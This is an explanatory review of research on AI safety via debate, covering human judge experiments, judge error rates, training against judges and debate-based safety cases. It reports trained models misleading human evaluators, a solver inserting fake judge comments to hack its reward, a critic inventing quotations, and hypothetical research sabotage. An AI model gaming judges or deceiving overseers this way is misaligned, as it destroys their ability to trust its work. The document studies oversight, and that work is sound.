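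The other experiments also suggest that errors are uneven. Experts accepted 2% of faulty programs but 56% of faulty medical answers, so an average of the two would be misleading. Ought's judges differed so much on individual steps that chance must have played a part, but they also shared a tendency to believe what they read. Ought thought that unclear instructions might explain some of the disagreement.

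None of these experiments had the same person judge the same step on separate occasions, so they can't show how much of the error is random. They also don't show how often people err when a trained opponent chooses the step, which is the error rate a debate's verdict depends on. Nor do they show how much judgments change when the inputs change slightly. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls for experiments with people on how such small changes affect oversight protocols, and lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

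## What have experiments with human judges of debates found?

In most experiments on debate, people read an exchange and choose a side, and the researchers check only whether that side was right. The experiments from 2019 to 2024 are dated, because the debaters were people or AI models far weaker than today's, but they include the most detailed study of why human judges go wrong.

### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

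Barnes and colleagues used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* for their practice debates at OpenAI in 2019. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who found the physics confusing had to choose. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

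The team first planned to show the debates to online crowdworkers and compare the results with two simpler conditions, one where judges answered without help and one where they read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The crowdworkers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The write-up gives no accuracy figures because the team gave up statistical comparisons and instead looked for failures and changed the rules to prevent them.

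Early on, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore introduced recursion, in which each round dealt with a single disputed claim from the round before.

Narrow claims turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

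The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether the displacement includes the air. Either reply makes one step of the argument plainly false, and if different copies give different replies, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so when a human debater thought the other had changed the meaning of a claim to suit the later debate, they instead went back, settled the meaning, and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure how much it helped judges.

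The experimenters also had both debaters present a case at the same time, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's framing of the problem.

One of the failures, an example of the obfuscated arguments problem, had nothing to do with the judge. Beth Barnes played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, since it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the faulty step.

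### Short arguments about long stories

Later researchers mostly replaced physics with reading comprehension, which makes it easy to give the debaters knowledge the judge lacks. They took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 crowdworkers who acted as judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

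Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised it to 72% to 74%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (68% to 72%). In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

The writers in this experiment had not responded to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round, in which ten professional writers attacked the existing arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a trial run. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer.

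Among the judges who answered, 78% of those who read both rounds of arguments were right, compared with 81% of those who saw only the story and quotations. With stronger encouragement to abstain when unsure, both figures were 83%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The judges in both experiments could look at the story themselves, so they didn't have to rely entirely on the debaters.

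### Debate against a single adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had the full text of a story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. The 19 participants acted as both judges and debaters, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge could stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

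The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where an AI system may learn to sound truthful to an evaluator who can't check its claims.

Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

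Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, they still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the adviser was human. It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared earlier in the same debate. The researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between conditions.

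AI debaters did better a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. Both debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, with up to 900 words in total, and software verified the quotations. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after testing how well they agreed with each other and explained their choices. Those 21 made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

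Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy with debate was close to the 89% that earlier readers achieved with the full story. In half of the debates, the judges could ask the debaters questions between rounds, but this made no difference to accuracy.

Judges also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts on uninterrupted debates, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A developer could use only the confident verdicts for training and send the other debates to more judges.

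These results depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges are unlikely to have strong feelings about an obscure science fiction story, so these experiments provide little evidence about belief bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or one copy argued alone, with access to reference sources in both cases.

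In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, while in 448 consultancies it fell from 61% to 60%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, where it was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit came from judges keeping opinions that were already right. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

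The adviser in a consultancy can be very convincing. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it. Across all consultancies where the adviser was wrong, including those where the judge began with the same wrong answer, judges reached the right verdict 37% of the time, compared with 84% when the adviser was right.

This makes the comparison sensitive to how often the adviser is right, which the experiment fixed at about half. If the adviser were right with probability q and judges behaved the same way, their accuracy would be

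0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

At q = 70%, this equals the 70% that judges achieved with debate. If the adviser were right more often than that, consultancy would be the better method in this experiment. Real AI systems usually try to give the right answer and often succeed. Beating an adviser who is wrong half the time therefore shows that debate resists deception, but not that it improves on an ordinary AI assistant.

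### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used this harder comparison, known as open consultancy, in their work on confirmation bias. The AI system gives its own answer, and people know that the system is usually correct.

In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. A reanalysis found that people who talked to the model for longer did worse on factual exam questions, although the original result had seemed to show that people could catch the model's mistakes by questioning it. On these questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. They were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all.

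Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 65% of every kind of question. Together they score

30% + 70% × 65% = 75.5%

This beats the model by more than ten points, although the person has caught no mistakes through questioning. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model. They found no such pattern for questions about stories, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand.

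A preliminary experiment gave each of 192 participants four two-choice questions that most people can't answer from memory, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Before talking to it, they were right 55% of the time.

Afterwards, the participants were right 71% of the time. Half of them had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half. Participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

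The extended version by Recchia and colleagues gives enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. Participants reached the right answer on only 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, so they ended up with the model's wrong answer about 62% of the time. When the model was right, they rejected its answer about 18% of the time. Not all of the 72 successes reflected good judging, since in 20 of them the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways.

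Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, and participants who read them generally moved less towards the model's answer. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other participants' did, and the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average. A bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

In the main experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on surgery, Lojban and the two areas of law. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer.

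Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Many found nothing against the answer and took that as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

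0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

A search that could not have exposed the mistake should not raise confidence. Domain experts judged only 39% of GPT-4's research questions for the answers it got wrong likely to point a non-expert towards the truth. Participants who worked through the whole list may have felt thorough while mostly following questions that would not lead them to the truth.

The experiments tested only two simple kinds of help, so they provide little evidence about debates in which the two sides can answer each other over several rounds. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a leading AI model.

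### The largest recent experiment

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 write all the arguments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed may also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them. Each participant chose between two statements of this kind, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text from which they could show verified quotations.

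Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who judged a debate alone, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51% to 49% among those with a single adviser. Two other groups also read debates and gave their own verdicts before discussing them. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
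|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48% | 59% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51% | 49% |

The rise from 41% to 58% probably exaggerates the benefit of debate. That group started below 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised its accuracy by nine points. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, since 92 coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The three groups together give firmer evidence that debate helped, because 59% of 324 people answering correctly is very unlikely to be luck. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker, because only 80 people had a single adviser.

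Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time. This suggests the benefit may carry over to related questions, but the result was not significantly above chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined the individual verdicts into group decisions. They report that majority voting raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 46% to 65%. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Before the debate, individual judges were right slightly less than half the time, and voting lowered accuracy, as the theory predicts. After the debate, individual judges were already right about 61% of the time, so majority voting added only about two points and weighting about four or five. If judges who are right 61% of the time err independently, a majority of three should be right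 about 66% of the time.

Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62% after groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

The researchers wrote the true and false statements without having experts check them, so some of the apparent errors may come from faulty questions. They also describe the task as structurally simple. It was difficult because participants lacked knowledge, not because the arguments had many steps.

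### What lay behind the wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict can come from a judge who misunderstood the debate, an honest debater who argued badly, or a question without a clear answer. Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns add to more than 100%.

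| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
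| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | not applicable | 52% |

The second row, which covers nine of the 154 debates (about 6%), roughly shows how often judges err when the honest debater argues well. This rate is similar to some error rates for experts judging single sentences, although here the judge had to follow a whole exchange.

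Some of these errors look easy to prevent. In a third of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the honest debater had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases.

Better debaters would avoid the most common problem in the table. Khan and colleagues also found that the main source of error in their debates was weak arguments for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. But training would improve dishonest debaters too. The human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case 84% is too optimistic.

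It is hard to say how much of the error rate comes from bad questions. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct, and estimated from their replies that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. If so, nearly half of the 16% error rate comes from bad questions. Yet the researchers blamed a faulty question for only three of the 24 wrong verdicts. The 92.5% estimate may be too low, because debaters and judges can sometimes guess which answer the question's author had in mind.

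These causes also need different remedies. Adding judges would help when errors come from inattention, but much less when judges share a mistaken intuition, and not at all when the honest debater never mentions the decisive passage.

### Why the results don't measure compounding

All the accuracy figures from these debates describe judgements about a whole exchange. Khan and colleagues note that the original proposal was stricter, with the judge ruling on only one part of the argument, but they wanted to know whether reading full transcripts was already useful. There was little reason to add recursion, because a transcript of a few hundred words is short enough to read in full and most questions about a story don't need a long chain of reasoning.

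The experiments also gave judges different instructions. Under the 2019 rules, the judge ruled on the final claim and read the earlier rounds only for context. Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so judges could use anything in the transcript, including how evasive a debater seemed. In 13% of the debates that judges got wrong, such superficial behaviour decided the verdict.

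We therefore can't work out an error rate per step from these figures. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong 12% of the time. If each debate depended on a single point, their error rate on that point would also be 12%. If the right verdict required ten independent rulings to all be correct, an error rate of about 1.3% on each would produce the same result. And if judges could misjudge several points and still choose the right side, their error rate on each point could be well above 12%.

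To measure how errors build up, researchers would have to run debates on the same questions at several depths, with a known correct answer for every step. They could then record each ruling and compare the final error rate with the rate expected from the individual rulings. Ought's experiment recorded judgements on separate steps, but no debater chose which step would decide the outcome. In the OpenAI debates, debaters did choose, and even the dishonest side could decide which disputed claim to pursue, but the team published no error rates.

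## Do trained debaters find the questions on which the judge is wrong?

In most of these experiments, the debaters were either people or AI models not trained to win. Training rewards a debater whenever the judge rules in its favour, even if the ruling is wrong, so the relevant error rate is the judge's against trained debaters.

Suppose a dishonest Alice knows 100 ways to defend a false claim, and the judge rejects 98 of them. If she picks one at random, the judge accepts the claim 2% of the time. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the odds that she picks one of the two successful defences by 1.5. The same judge then accepts the claim 54% of the time after 10 rounds and 99% after 20, even if Alice doesn't understand why those two defences work.

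Bob's reward pulls the other way, so the outcome depends on who controls the choice. Suppose Alice has two arguments for the false claim. The first contains two flaws, one that the judge misses 90% of the time and one that the judge misses 10% of the time. The second contains a single flaw that the judge misses 40% of the time. If Alice could choose the step for the judge to rule on, she would use the first argument and win 90% of the time. If Bob chooses, he points to the more obvious flaw, so Alice does better with the second argument and wins 40% of the time. With perfect play on both sides, the chance that the judge accepts a false claim is

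max over Alice's arguments of (min over the flaws in each argument of β)

For a true claim, Bob looks for the correct step that the judge is most likely to reject, and Alice looks for an argument without such steps. Her chance of losing is

min over Alice's arguments of (max over the steps in each argument of α)

An opponent therefore helps a lot if every argument for a false claim contains an obvious flaw that Bob can find, and much less if one subtle flaw is enough to argue for the claim.

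### Training on approval alone

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens to human evaluators when the model has no opponent. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. Models trained on people's judgements scored the answers about passages. Programs earned reward by passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on simple tests of their own.

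Wen and colleagues then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the untrained models', but that work was hardly more correct.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test in which three AI judges faced the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level maths problems. This table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers before and after training.

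| Judge | Task | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Passages, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| People | Passages, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| People | Programs | 30% | 48% |
| AI model, 1.5 billion parameters | Maths | 56% | 98% |
| AI model, 3 billion parameters | Maths | 36% | 78% |
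| AI model, 7 billion parameters | Maths | 22% | 54% |

The figures for people cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the model presented its wrong answers, not from a change in the questions. The trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

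Several of these rates cross 50%, above which majority voting makes errors more likely. In the first row, if each evaluator independently had the average chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of five would accept it 33% of the time before training and 77% after.

The mistakes that judges miss can be simple. In one solution that the largest judge in the table accepted, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Every other step was correct. An opponent would only have had to point to that sum to show the error.

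A judge's error rate before a model is trained against it is a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards. Wang trained an even smaller model against three judges from different developers, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The judges' false-acceptance rates rose from 16% to 47%, from 28% to 76%, and from 27% to 89%. Wang also tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how badly new judges would do, but the results were inconclusive. All these models are far weaker than today's leading systems.

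### Training with an opponent

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. When they instead trained the model as a single adviser, it became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself more.

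However, most of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from showing the judge both cases. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single adviser, 75% after reading two opposing cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an opponent's rebuttals help the judge avoid mistakes.

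*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared similar methods without training the debaters. In one version, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. When it chose correctly, the judge did slightly worse with a debate than with a single adviser, but when it chose wrongly, the judge was less likely to accept its answer after a debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. A model in the role of Alice solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was correct. In one of the two setups compared, a critic, Bob, first argued that she was wrong. The same model learned both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

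Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that looked as if the judge or Bob had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Averaging eight verdicts from the same judge to compute the reward didn't prevent this, because the trick worked on all eight.

With Bob, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

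Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable.

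Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues saw more of this behaviour in a similar experiment. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

The debaters in these experiments seem to have learned ways of writing that convince the judge on many questions, more than they learned which questions the judge gets wrong. When Kenton and colleagues used a smaller set of training problems, Alice's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than her skill at maths did. This is a problem for Irving's proposal to let Bob overwrite the judge on a small fraction of questions, because these ways of writing can cause errors on almost any question.

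Kenton and colleagues also tried training Alice, without an opponent, to write short, numbered steps, hoping the judge would find them easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

In all these experiments, the judge read the whole exchange instead of ruling on one chosen step. Guan and Hou trained models in a protocol that ends in one ruling, but training barely changed their prover, so it is hard to tell what a successfully trained prover would have learned.

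### Can style sway human judges of a debate?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people fall for persuasive tricks in a debate. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using first impressions, extra length, logical fallacies or technical jargon.

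The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The data did not establish an effect for any of the four techniques individually.

Nobody trained these debaters, but the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. This is a mild version of the selection that happens in training. However, the researchers left the opponent's original words unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the trick. Honest debaters can also use these techniques, so the effect need not favour the false side if both sides learn them equally well.

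### When a model replaces the human judge

Training can require far more verdicts than people can give, so developers often train a model to predict human verdicts and use it as the judge. If this model learns the most common verdict on each question, it behaves like a very large panel and repeats the mistakes that most people make.

The model also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the majority of people are wrong on 10% of questions and the model disagrees with the majority on 5%. On yes-or-no questions, the model is then wrong on between 5% and 15%, depending on how many of its disagreements correct a human mistake. Debaters can learn to exploit both the human mistakes that the model repeats and the mistakes it adds.

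Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how a model can learn to exploit human weaknesses by training against a stand-in for human evaluators. The stand-in's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a human evaluator, almost as high as the 0.63 between two human evaluators. The training made people much more likely to accept the model's faulty programs, even though the model had never received a verdict from them.

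Arnesen and colleagues found signs of the other kind of error. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They also tested their debaters and single advisers with a different AI judge. Debaters' success with one judge almost perfectly predicted their success with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for single advisers was only 0.51. The advisers had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the judge they were trained with.

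AI judges, like the experts in *FindTheFlaws*, tend to accept too much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. Combining several AI judges often improves accuracy only a little, because they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model.

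Carro and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel mattered more than its size. Groups of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed their verdicts. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in groups that mixed models and personas. In groups of similar judges, it went from 51% to 48%, which was not a statistically significant change. Judges in a minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict, and in the similar groups they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

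### How a safety case handles judge error

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, with a model that simulates human judges.

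Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. Their argument needs an upper limit on how often human judges are systematically wrong and another on how often the simulated judge systematically differs from them. The sum of these limits is an upper limit on how often the simulated judge is systematically wrong.

To establish the first limit, they suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects, and that nobody knows how low the limit has to be. For the second, they would test whether the simulating model can deliberately misrepresent human judgement. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Wang suggest that the trials should also use fully trained debaters, because the same judge may do much worse against them.

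The case can tolerate some mistakes because it assumes a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The agent works in an isolated data centre that the company resets after each run, and training continues while the agent is in use. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, T the number of decisions, and ε the fraction that are wrong after debate training. Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit on the total loss of the order of

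ρk√T + ρεT

The first term covers the loss from correcting the agent when its behaviour drifts. This loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second term covers mistakes that debate training leaves in place, and the loss from these stays at ρε per decision however long the agent runs. Retraining with the same judge doesn't remove these mistakes, so the argument relies on each one causing little loss.

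Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake is as harmful as possible, and argue that serious sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, fewer than one run in a million contains that many. But if they are concentrated in a few runs, those runs could contain 30 or more. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on average.

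The company also puts the agent's finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes all of them. Repeated debates help against random errors, but a flaw the judge always misses could get through every time. Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of its hardest parts.

### Mistakes that survive review

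Three of the same researchers later argued that the remaining mistakes could be especially hard to notice. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, but some tasks still have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour in situations too dangerous to test.

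Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a body of research contains 100 mistakes and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers would catch 8 of them. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch only 29% of its mistakes instead of 80%, so finding few mistakes is much weaker evidence that few exist.

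AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers miss, but this error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound within its scope. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all of them wrong, that chance rises to at least 5%. AI agents make this problem worse because copies of one model share their training and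 many of their blind spots.

Checking the papers in pairs for shared assumptions is not enough, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three facts: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but knowing both determines the third.

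Bowkis and colleagues think that existing debate protocols don't solve this problem. A debate usually splits a claim into sub-claims that together prove it, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings whose errors are related in complicated ways. Prover-estimator debate works with probabilities but cannot check whether pieces of evidence are independent. As one remedy, they propose that an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture most of what the collection showed, so that reviewers have fewer findings to check and combine.

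The argument about hidden mistakes fits the findings of Wang and of Wen and colleagues on models trained without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic can prevent much of the damage in mathematics, where it can point to a definite error. For them, the most important open question is whether this also works on tasks without checkable answers, the kind that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such tasks through problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, so that researchers can measure how much a protocol helps the non-experts.
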